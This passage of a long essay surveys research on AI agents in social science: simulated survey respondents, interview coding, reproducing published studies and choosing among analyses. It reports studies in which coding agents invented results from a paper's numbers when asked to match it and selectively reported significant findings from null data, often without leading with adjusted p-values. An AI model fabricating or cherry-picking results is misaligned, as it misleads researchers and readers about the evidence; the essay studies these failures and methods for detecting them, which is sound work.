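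| How much answers vary | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The failure on ideology is partly excusable, because most questions covered everyday matters on which conservatives and liberals barely differed. The failure on variation is more serious, because the human ranking was very stable. Simulated people agreed with each other too much. A good ranking can also hide large errors on single questions. For example, the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had.

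Other tests found larger problems. The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their company sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the pattern is what we would expect if models do best on questions that pollsters ask often.

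A simulated sample can match the average answer to every question and still contain people who don't resemble the real respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of 100 answers. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person, then divided a high percentile of those distances by the same figure for real people compared with each other. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample is as good as another human sample. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. Drawing each answer at random from the real distribution for that question, with no attempt to create a coherent person, scored better on both surveys, at 1.16 and 1.25.

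That comparison favours the random method, which used the real answers when the models did not. Stronger models and longer answer histories brought some scores close to or below the random method's. But none matched a simple statistical model that also reproduced how pairs of answers go together. This matters for the immigration question, which is about how answers go together. If simulated people who dislike immigration are too likely or too unlikely to oppose benefits, a study based on them will give the wrong answer even if it gets both averages right.

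### Piloting a survey or replacing its respondents

Bafna and colleagues propose using simulations to choose questions, not to replace respondents. A team with 40 possible questions about benefits and room for 10 could drop those that nearly every simulated person answers the same way. The team might drop a good question by mistake, but real people would still supply the data. If the team published the simulated answers as public opinion, no later step would catch errors in them. The team would also still need to ask people whether they understand the questions, which this test did not cover.

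Researchers can also combine simulated answers with real ones. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the correction formula to surveys, using a random sample of real people to correct model predictions for a large population. The method could make a survey more precise, but it still needs the real sample.

Whether simulated people could ever acceptably replace respondents depends on what a poll is for. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting something that hasn't happened. Forecasting an election doesn't require interviewing voters, and a simulation is good enough if it predicts the count well. A researcher who wants to know what people think now has no later count to use as a check, and can test a simulation only against a survey of people. Pew Research Center also refuses to substitute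 AI because it sees the point of polling as asking real people for their views, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer.

Experiments on simulated people also leave many design choices to the researcher. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's later estimates, as it does with people. Across 2,430 versions, which varied the model, the prompt and other details, the results ranged from a strong human-like effect to the reverse. Each extra version costs pennies, which makes selective reporting easy, so Vaccaro wants researchers to register their models and prompts in advance and disclose how many they tried.

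### Interviews and fieldwork

With interviews, researchers often don't know in advance which categories they need. They read the transcripts repeatedly, attach short codes such as "fear of losing housing" to passages, and group the codes into themes. An agent can quickly produce a plausible list of themes, but whether that list is useful depends on the kind of study.

Using a fixed codebook to count how many people mention housing is text labelling, and it carries the same risks. In *Using large language models for qualitative analysis can introduce serious bias* (2025), Julian Ashwin, Aditya Chhabra and Vijayendra Rao analysed interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and found that the models' errors were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed, like the errors about sarcasm in the example above. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but a researcher would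 need people to code some of the transcripts to find out.

Reflexive qualitative researchers have a deeper objection. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, argue that researchers create themes, rather than find them, by reading interviews in the light of theory and personal experience. Researchers should explain how that background shaped their reading, and two researchers can legitimately arrive at different themes. A match between an AI's themes and a human's therefore wouldn't show that the AI can do this work. In 2025 Braun and Clarke joined an open letter that rejected generative AI for reflexive research, on the grounds that a model has no experience of its own to help it make sense of other people's.

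Suppose a woman tells an interviewer, "I've nothing against them, but the town is full." An AI agent might code this as opposition to immigration. The interviewer, who knows that the local clinic closed last month and noticed her hesitate before "them", might take it as a complaint about cuts to public services. If the agent is right, the remark suggests that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, but if the interviewer is right, she may want more social spending.

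One reply is that the agent would have considered the second reading if the interviewer's notes had mentioned the clinic. That is a fair point about the clinic, but people rarely write down every hesitation. Besides, many qualitative researchers don't share the reflexive view. They want codes that a second person could reproduce, so agreement with human coders is a reasonable test for them. An agent can also help by looking for passages that contradict the researcher's interpretation, while the researcher makes the final decision. Reflexive researchers could object that its suggestions will steer the reading, which is a good reason to ask for them only after finishing a first analysis.

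The reflexive argument holds for studies meant to explain how a particular researcher came to understand particular people. If a model did the interpreting, such a study would have nothing to report. The model's interpretation may still be correct, or useful to someone with a different purpose.

In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) is more worried about which studies researchers will choose to do. Crockett, a psychologist whose laboratory uses machine learning to analyse social media, expects researchers to favour questions that suit automated tools. Crockett argues for continued investment in qualitative and ethnographic work because some parts of social life are hard to quantify. Without that investment, easy text labelling could draw researchers towards whatever people have already written down.

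Fieldwork is the hardest part to delegate. An ethnographer might spend months in a benefits office, watching who gets help and who gives up. An agent can transcribe and translate recordings and search the notes if the people in them have agreed to that, and a chatbot can interview people by text. But if applicants with foreign names waited longer and the ethnographer didn't write that down, analysing the notes won't reveal it.

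## Writing code and reproducing published results

Writing the code that cleans the data and runs the analysis is the strongest case for delegation, because a researcher can give explicit instructions and anyone can rerun the finished code. When the agent reproduces a published study, the researcher can also compare the agent's numbers with those in the paper.

Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, argues that the process leading from a dataset to a paper should be principled (the researcher made reasonable decisions), implemented (the code carries them out) and documented (other people can easily check that it does). Brady and Finnigan's decision to compare each country with itself at an earlier date is an example of the first. Their program implements that decision, and the archived copy documents it. Rainey considers it indisputable that AI can help with implementing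 and documenting, but finds its help with principled decisions "more complicated".

Rainey estimates that a typical political science project has 500 to 2,500 lines of code, and mistakes in them are hard to see. In one of Rainey's examples, a paper describes a distribution with a variance of 2, but the software treats the 2 as a standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. Rainey thinks an AI model will almost always find such a mismatch and a person almost never will, and so recommends using AI extensively to check for errors, whoever wrote the code.

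### Rerunning a study's own code

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested implementation separately from the other two. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, contains 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. An agent receives a study's data and code, without the title or the researchers' names, and has no web access. It has to get the code running and answer questions about the results, such as the size of a coefficient or whether an effect is significant.

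The team first ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. A wrong answer is therefore the agent's fault and not the original researchers'. The exceptions are ten of the 221 tasks, which are impossible because data or code is missing. The correct answer to those is "No Data". The scores are averages over three runs:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
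|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks where the agent could not get a result | 0% | 17.8% |

Much of the gap comes from repairing old code, which often refers to folders on the original researcher's computer or relies on software that has since changed. Claude Code fixed all such problems without being told how. Codex often failed to fix them, even with extra instructions. It scored only 47.2% when given the same instructions as Claude Code. Newer models have since replaced both.

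The agents probably did not remember the answers. Claude Code could name the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers, and it reproduced results about as well for papers published after its training data ended. Hiding titles and authors still matters. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older test of the same kind, both agents scored 100% when they could see this information. After the team removed it, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

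All these scores are for code that is known to work. A researcher who downloads an archive at random should expect worse results.

### Recognising that a result cannot be reproduced

An agent that checks published work also has to admit when it can't do the job. The ten impossible tasks tested this under three conditions:

| What the agent received | Claude Code: correct "No Data" answers | Codex: correct "No Data" answers |
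|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| The published paper as well | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The paper and a request to match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The request in the last row was to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to those in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues say this wording led both agents to invent results using numbers from the paper. That explanation fits Codex, whose score fell from 90% to 60%, but not Claude Code, which had already dropped to 63.3% when it received the paper without the request. The percentages are rough because they come from only ten tasks and three runs.

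The request also raised Codex's score across all 221 tasks from 65.4% with the paper alone to 74.1%, largely because Codex almost stopped giving up on broken code. Someone who wants an independent check should still keep the published results from the agent until it has finished, then compare the two.

### Reproducing Brady and Finnigan with and without their code

Working code contains all the small decisions its writer made. In the project where agents also designed their own immigration studies, Alizadeh and colleagues tested what happens without it by asking Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's article. Each agent made ten attempts at each of five levels of information. The lowest level gave the agent little more than the task, and the next three added the statistical model, the published results and the original code in turn. The highest gave it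 everything, including access to the web.

An exact match required the same significance marker, odds ratio and z-score, with both numbers correct to three decimal places. The odds ratio shows how the odds of supporting a policy change as immigration rises, and the z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error. Claude Code and Codex both matched all 72 coefficients when they had the original code. When they had only the methods text, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% and Codex 1.1%.

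The agents recovered the general pattern much more often. Given the methods text, Claude Code got both the sign and the significance right for 68.6% of the coefficients, and Codex for 77.8%. With the regression specification, those figures rose to 92.5% and 97.8%. The paper's labels for the lower levels are inconsistent, so it is not entirely clear how much information the agents had behind the first pair of figures.

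Even when given the published results, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of them exactly, so it was evidently not copying them. Codex averaged 39.4% at this level, but some of its runs were almost perfect and others close to zero. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, this is probably because some runs recreated the original statistical package's procedure, while others used a Python version that gave a different third decimal. The score treats these harmless mismatches the same way as more serious ones that come from analysing different people or defining a variable differently.

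### Judgements inside routine work

Even those scores depended on some help. At the levels without the original code, the team supplied three details missing from Brady and Finnigan's article and its supplement. How to treat the income value 999,996 is a fourth such detail. Each of the four involves a decision that can affect the estimate, although they all look like clerical work.

The first detail was how to group people. Brady and Finnigan's categories count three of the survey's employment codes as part-time work and five as being outside the labour force. They also reduce seven levels of education in 1996, and six in 2006, to three. Another researcher could reasonably choose different categories, which would change who is compared with whom.

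The second was timing. Brady and Finnigan paired the 1996 survey with 1995 immigration figures and the 2006 survey with 2005 figures. This one-year lag reflects an assumption about how quickly opinion responds to immigration, so an agent that used same-year figures would be making a different assumption, not a coding error.

The third was how to match country numbers, because the 1996 survey has its own numbering. Most countries have only one correct match, but the catalogue of decisions from the 73-team study lists West Germany, East Germany and Northern Ireland separately, so a researcher may first have to decide what counts as a country.

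Any careful analyst would mark the income value as missing. The analyst must then either drop the respondents with missing incomes or estimate what they earn. If people who refuse to state their income also have unusual views on benefits, dropping them changes the result.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in many other articles. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but no code or results, for 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. Depending on the agent, between 75% and 91% of the coefficients had the right sign, while always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones.

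Mismatches most often occurred because the article did not fully describe what the code did. A language model assigned the causes, and human auditors confirmed 33 of the 49 they checked. One paper, for example, did not state which number in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code assumed it was 100, while another agent, running on GPT-5.4, assumed 200 and happened to be right. When an agent guesses correctly, anyone who looks only at the result will miss the gap in the article.

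Agents have to make more of these decisions when a researcher asks them to extend a study. In January 2026 Hall, who later co-created SnyderBench, had Claude Code update a 2020 paper on the effects of mailing every voter a ballot. Graham Straus then rebuilt the update by hand. As Straus and Hall (2026) report in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, the agent reproduced the original estimates exactly. In the new data, however, it left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington and, unlike the original paper, based turnout on presidential votes alone. These faults made little difference to the main estimate. Claude Code put the effect on the Democrats' vote share at 0.3 percentage points, and Straus put it at 0.4.

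The choice of start date for the policy in California mattered more. Claude Code dated the policy in each county from when the county joined a state voting scheme, as the original paper had. But California has mailed a ballot to every voter since 2020. Counting every county as having the policy from that year raises the estimate to 0.9 points, but leaves no counties without the policy for comparison after 2020. Testing the code can't show which definition is better, because both versions run correctly.

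### Errors that run without a warning

Software stops with an error message when a file is missing or a command is misspelt, but it will run a valid command that does the wrong thing. Suppose a survey has 1,000 Swedish respondents in 1996 and another 1,000 in 2006, and a second file lists Sweden's foreign-born share for each year. An agent that joins the two files by country alone turns 2,000 rows into 4,000, because each respondent now appears once with the 1996 share and once with the 2006 share. Comparing Swedish opinion at the two levels of immigration will therefore show an effect of exactly zero, whatever the true effect is, and a researcher who expects a null result might accept it.

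A join that matches no rows can be mistaken for a null result. In an example from *DataSage* (2025), an agent had to measure how a summer marketing campaign affected sales. One file stored its dates as text and the other in a date format, so no rows matched, and the empty result led to the misleading conclusion that the campaign had "no impact".

Miscoded missing values can distort results in either direction. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, had small models prepare 102 variables from a long-running survey of young people in England. The models run on a researcher's own computer, which matters for confidential data. The weakest model that produced usable output coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, which made them look like real answers. People who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower at 32 than the rest in the correct data,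 but £10.60 higher in the faulty data. The best model reproduced all six of the team's test regressions exactly.

The script with the faulty code ran without warnings, and Nixon and colleagues found the mistake only by comparing every cell with a dataset that people had prepared. A new study has no such dataset, so the researcher needs other checks:

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| A join duplicates respondents | Count the rows before and after |
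| A join loses a country or year | Count the respondents in each country and year |
| 999,996 counts as an income | Look at the highest and lowest values |
| A missing answer becomes a valid category | Tabulate the old codes against the new ones |
| The code does something else unintended | Have someone write it again independently and compare the datasets |

Software can run some of these checks. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR had scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent had delivered a wrong result that looked normal, without reporting a problem. The team then built RADAR, which inspects an agent's commands as it works. For example, RADAR blocks a join that doesn't specify how to pair the rows, and a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada".

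Across the same 1,054 tasks, RADAR produced 289 silent errors and DS-STAR produced 405. Faulty transformations of the data, such as bad joins, affected 12.4% of the results DS-STAR delivered and 3.7% of those RADAR delivered. The rates for choosing the wrong data or scope were closer, at 17.6% for DS-STAR and 15.6% for RADAR. Yan and colleagues tested general data analysis, not social science, but the smaller improvement in choosing data and scope makes sense. A program can detect that a join has no key without any information about the purpose of the study, but it can't detect that an agent has picked the wrong years without that information.

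*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) describes an experiment on reproducing published research in which teams with AI assistance gained no measurable advantage and detected fewer major errors than teams without it. This seems to contradict Rainey's advice, but the experiment used general-purpose language models, which reproduced only 37% of results by themselves, and the best verifiers have since become much better at finding errors. Rainey's advice is probably sound for current agents, as long as the researcher still does the checks in the table when an agent reports no errors.

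Those checks can't reveal a defensible choice that the researcher never knew about, such as the one-year lag. The researcher needs a record of the agent's decisions to find such choices. Claude Code kept poor records of its data collection in Hall's test, possibly because the instructions did not ask for them clearly enough. A researcher should therefore ask for a list of every choice that the instructions left open, with the alternatives, and read it before looking at the estimates.

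## Choosing among defensible analyses

The researcher should read the list of choices before the estimates because a p-value is valid only if nobody chose the analysis for its result. Reporting the best of 20 independent tests, for example, gives a significant result at the 5% level about 64% of the time even when every effect is zero.

Much milder selection also raises the false-positive rate. *Inference after coding agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich) gives the example of an agent with two analyses to choose from. The agent reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. If the first effect is really zero, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half the time overall, but more often when p is small. Among the runs in which it reports the first analysis, p is at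 or below 0.05 in 9.75% of cases, nearly double the 5% expected without selection.

A stronger preference for small p-values produces more false positives. In one of the economists' simulations, a program tests six independent outcomes with no real effects, then reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Its chance of reporting a significant result is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁶), or about 22%.

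### An analysis for less than two cents

Trying another specification used to take a researcher hours, which limited how many anyone tried. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 models each. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, less than two cents per model.

Comparing many analysts has also become cheaper and faster. A well-known study of financial markets needed 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a version of it with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558.

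The cost of recruiting and paying human participants limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try. Vaccaro points out that simulated participants remove this limit, and so do agents that analyse a fixed dataset.

Running a hundred models isn't dishonest, and a researcher who reports them all shows how much the result depends on the choices made in the analysis. Reporting only one is a problem because it hides that dependence from readers.

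### Opposing beliefs and the same data

Miao and colleagues gave agents the immigration question, survey data from five ISSP waves, and a short paragraph stating a belief about how immigration affects support for the welfare state. Twenty agents received a pro-immigration belief and twenty an anti-immigration one. All had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told which result to report. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds, and then chose one of its 100 models as its finding.

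The anti-immigration agents tended to report that immigration reduces support, and the pro-immigration agents tended to report the opposite. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap that Borjas and Breznau's study of ideological bias found between human teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.028 means that the two camps' estimates of how much support changes with a one-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.8 percentage points. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute the evidence for ideological bias among the human teams. If they are right, the 72% figure is unreliable, but the gap between the agents is unaffected.

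To check whether the gap reflected something real in the data, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any link with opinion. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. The agents' choices must have produced that gap, since there was no effect to find. It was less than half the original gap, though, so the agents presumably found more to disagree about in the real data. Stated beliefs also shifted the findings on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

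The agents logged every model, so the team could trace how the gap arose. In the first round the two groups' estimates were nearly identical. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. For example, agents from both camps saw small negative estimates in simple regressions. An anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them and planned to compare each country with itself over time. A competent analyst might have responded either way. The choice of which model to report widened the gap further, because the reported model was usually closer to the agent's assigned belief than the average model in its last round.

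The measure of immigration mattered most. Using the stock of immigrants multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, while using the flow multiplied them by 5.3. The odds of using the flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Engzell's criticism of the 73-team study also applies here, because an agent that switches from stock to flow partly changes the question. But the gap between the two groups of agents was similar when Miao and colleagues fixed both the outcome and the immigration measure in advance, so the remaining choices, such as the sample and the control variables, were enough to produce it.

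Reviewers found no major errors in most of the analyses. An AI reviewer from a different company read a summary of each of the 160 analyses across the four questions and passed 137 (86%). It passed the two sides of each question at similar rates. People with PhD-level statistical training also rated 40 of the analyses, three people to each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). They often disagreed, so that figure is rough. More importantly, all the reviewers saw a description of only the chosen analysis, not the 99 alternatives, which is roughly what journal referees see too.

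Stated beliefs may no longer affect the results that newer models report. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment after correcting the public data file, which had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant result that matched their belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agents did.

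### Asking for a compelling finding

Newer agents still choose which findings to report based on the results, as the economists found when they changed the request. The economists invented an employment programme with 2,000 participants and generated 100 datasets in which it had no effect on anything. They asked the agents to find one compelling and defensible result to motivate a team's next study. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, two follow-up dates and any group of participants. If they had chosen without regard to the results, about 5% of the findings they reported would have been significant.

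| Agent | Reported findings that were significant |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The request didn't tell the agents to cheat, and many researchers with a grant deadline might write something like it. The agents used valid tests but reported the ones that happened to come out well. When the economists took programs that agents had written for similar datasets and ran them on fresh data with no effect, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, which is about what a valid test should give.

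All the agents except GPT-6-Luna adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count, but none gave the adjusted p-value as the main result. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports of significant findings opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding, so a hurried reader could easily have believed it.

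The adjustments were also unreliable. The simplest method multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so the adjusted value depends on what the agent counts. The economists gave GPT-6.1-Sol data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. It counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The count also leaves out tests that the agent would have run if the data had looked different.

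The Card and Krueger data show selection in individual choices. There are several ways to count a restaurant's employees, and GPT-6-Luna often used the same one regardless of the result, so its choices partly reflected which measure was most suitable. But it chose each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result than when it did not. Two AI reviewers still judged 99.5% of its analyses to be sound.

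Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, declined to lead with the most striking result in 97% of runs on this task, and the economists found no sign of selection. But it reported a significant finding for 74% of the datasets with no effects. A researcher therefore can't assume that an agent careful in one project will be careful in the next.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested how agents respond to pressure for a particular result in a study of 640 sessions, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). According to Miao and colleagues, suggesting a preferred direction shifted the estimates only modestly, but some explicit requests produced inflated ones. So an agent's resistance to hints is weak protection against a user who is determined to get a particular result.

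### Disagreement without any pressure

Agents also disagree when nobody assigns them a belief or asks for a striking result. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents answered six questions about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024, including whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both results can be true because the share price rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates.

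Agents running on different models favoured different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one standard statistic, and every agent running on Claude Opus used another. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in the original study used relative changes, though the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged trend lines. Because agents running on the same model often choose the same method, running one model many times can make a result look more settled than it is.

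Gao and Xiao tried two ways to bring the agents' estimates closer together. The first, written reviews by other AI agents, barely changed the spread. About 42% of the agents changed a measure after review, but they didn't move towards a common answer. The second, showing agents the five top-rated reports, reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure.

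But the agents seem to have been copying. Of those that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been towards it. So agreement among agents that have read each other's work is poor evidence that they have found the right analysis.

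### Mapping the alternatives to a published result

Gao and Xiao concluded that agents would be more useful for listing the defensible analyses than for agreeing on one. Running every combination of defensible choices and reporting all the results is called multiverse analysis. The method is older than AI agents, but few research teams had the resources to use it.

In their version, one agent reproduces a paper's main estimate and a second lists the choices that somebody could have made differently. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to calculate the p-values. It does this before any agent has estimated an alternative, so the results can't influence the ratings. A fourth agent writes and runs the code, and a fifth checks it. The checks are necessary, because one agent labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and the reviewing agent noticed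 before any person did.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. In most of the papers, the effect usually kept its published direction. It kept both its direction and its significance much less often, in 0% to 78% of specifications depending on the paper. One conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. Five of the ten papers described a result as robust when their own data did not support this.

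They then turned to a whole area of research. In Gao and Xiao (2026), *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, agents examined one main claim from each of 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, such as an American trial of different short-selling rules for some stocks. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications. For claims that an effect had a particular direction, the results were:

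| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimates that the agents reproduced | 42% |
| Specifications with the published direction, on average | 68% |
| Specifications with the published direction and p below 0.10, on average | 25% |
| Claims that depended on a single choice | 16% |

These figures don't mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. A real effect can lose significance when an alternative measure adds noise. The agents also found the original data for only 8 papers and rebuilt the data for the rest from current databases, sometimes with substitutes. Claims whose main estimate they reproduced held in 41% of specifications, compared with 14% for the others, so part of the apparent fragility may come from the agents' data.

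Another result is harder to attribute to bad data. The papers' own specifications supported 81% of the reproduced claims. Changing one choice reduced this to 64%, and changing three or more reduced it to 47%. We would expect this pattern if researchers had selected favourable specifications, but also if they understood their setting better than the agents did and chose more suitable measures. We can't tell which explanation is right from the specifications alone, so researchers need to give reasons for their choices. According to Gao and Xiao, the papers did not discuss 42% of the choices that agents considered most threatening to the claims.

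### Registering the analysis in advance

The simplest protection is to choose the analysis before seeing any results. In preregistration, a researcher deposits a dated plan that states the hypothesis, outcome, sample, control variables, statistical model and rule for judging the result. Anything the researcher tries later can still go in the paper, labelled as exploratory.

The details that Vaccaro wants registered for simulated participants, such as the exact model version and full prompt, also matter for AI analysts. So does the number of prompts the researcher tried beforehand, because a researcher who tried fifteen may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

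A plan for an AI analyst should fix the sample, controls and model, because agents with opposing beliefs still reached different results when the outcome and the immigration measure were fixed. It is safest to include the code too. Agents appear to follow such a plan reliably. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions and told it to report one named in advance, it did so in every replay, whatever the result.

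Vaccaro notes that registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which is what we would expect if registration limits selection. Registration works best when the data don't exist yet. The ISSP surveys are already public, so a researcher could have an agent run a thousand models and register the best one the same day. A complete log of the agent's work would make this harder to hide, but only if the researcher has to share logs from every session.

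A detailed plan also prevents the agent from adapting its analysis to the data, which is part of the reason for using one. One compromise is to let the agent explore half of the data and test its chosen analysis on the other half. But for the immigration question, this could leave only half of the countries for testing a hypothesis about countries.

### The m-value

A reader who is given one result would like to know how unusual it is among the results that other defensible analyses would have produced. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value ("m" for multiverse) as a measure of this. Agents first produce a large collection of analyses of the same data, and a reviewer removes those with major errors. Then:

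m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

Suppose the collection contains 4,000 analyses and a paper reports a z-statistic of −6. If 60 of the analyses give −6 or lower, the share is 1.5% and m is 0.03, so the result is unusual. If 800 do, the share is 20% and m is 0.40, so many other analysts could have reported something similar. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis, whereas a p-value concerns what would happen if the same analysis were applied to new data.

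For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used 60 agents, a third of them with no assigned belief, and kept 4,392 specifications, at a cost of about $100. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of the same surveys can show a significant effect in either direction. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. Of the 897 human estimates they examined, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' specifications.

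Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. But people and agents may simply analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent used, and Gao and Xiao also found that agents explored a narrower range of methods than people did. The human results could therefore look extreme next to the agents' results even without selective reporting.

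The m-value also depends on who contributes to the collection. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extremely anti-immigration instructions could make a strongly negative estimate look ordinary, even though the estimate and the data stayed the same. An unusual analysis may also be the best one. If most agents make the same poor choice, a researcher who avoids it will get a low m-value.

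### Replaying the agent on subsamples

Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent search freely among analyses, then measure how much the results influenced its choice. They can do this because an agent, unlike a person, can be restarted with no memory of the dataset.

Suppose the true effect is zero. If somebody had fixed the analysis in advance, the probability of a p-value at or below any number u would be u. The agent chose the analysis after seeing the data, so we need the probability of such a p-value given that the agent chose this analysis. Bayes' rule gives:

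Pr(p ≤ u | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen) = u × λ

Here λ is the selection multiplier. It is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when the p-value is at or below u, divided by the probability that it chooses the analysis at all. Putting the reported p-value in place of u gives the correction:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × λ

If the results don't influence the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. For the agent with two analyses described earlier, λ is 1.95 at a p-value of 0.05, which gives the 9.75% false-positive rate.

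The researcher estimates λ as follows:

1. Save the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the program on each.
3. Separate the subsamples where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one from the rest.
4. Restart the agent with its original instructions on subsamples from both groups, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.

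Posing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, the economists asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding in the immigration data for a policy brief. The agent tested six outcomes, and all the estimates were negative. It chose support for helping the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.0123. The result was awkward for the supposed client, but the agent had still selected the clearest of the six.

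The economists then replayed the agent 1,000 times, each time with 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 favourable replays (15.8%) and 32 of the other 500 (6.4%). If the true effect were zero, favourable datasets would make up only 1.23% of all datasets, so the overall probability of choosing the analysis is:

0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 ≈ 0.065

The multiplier is 0.158 divided by this figure, or 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 2.42 ≈ 0.03, which is still significant at the 0.05 level. With the same multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.03 would have become 0.07. This analysis had an m-value of 0.23, so it was not unusual among the agents' analyses. An agent can evidently choose an ordinary analysis because of its result, and the m-value would not show that.

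The correction rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The p-value would be valid if somebody had fixed the analysis in advance | The agent used the wrong standard errors |
| The sampled units are independent draws from one population | Neighbouring countries influence each other |
| Results influence the agent at least as much in the subsamples as in the full data | An effect that attracts the agent in 46 countries is too faint to notice in 16 |
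| The agent chooses the analysis reasonably often | The request is so open that the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice |
| The agent runs the analysis correctly, describes it accurately and recognises a match | It treats two different samples as the same |
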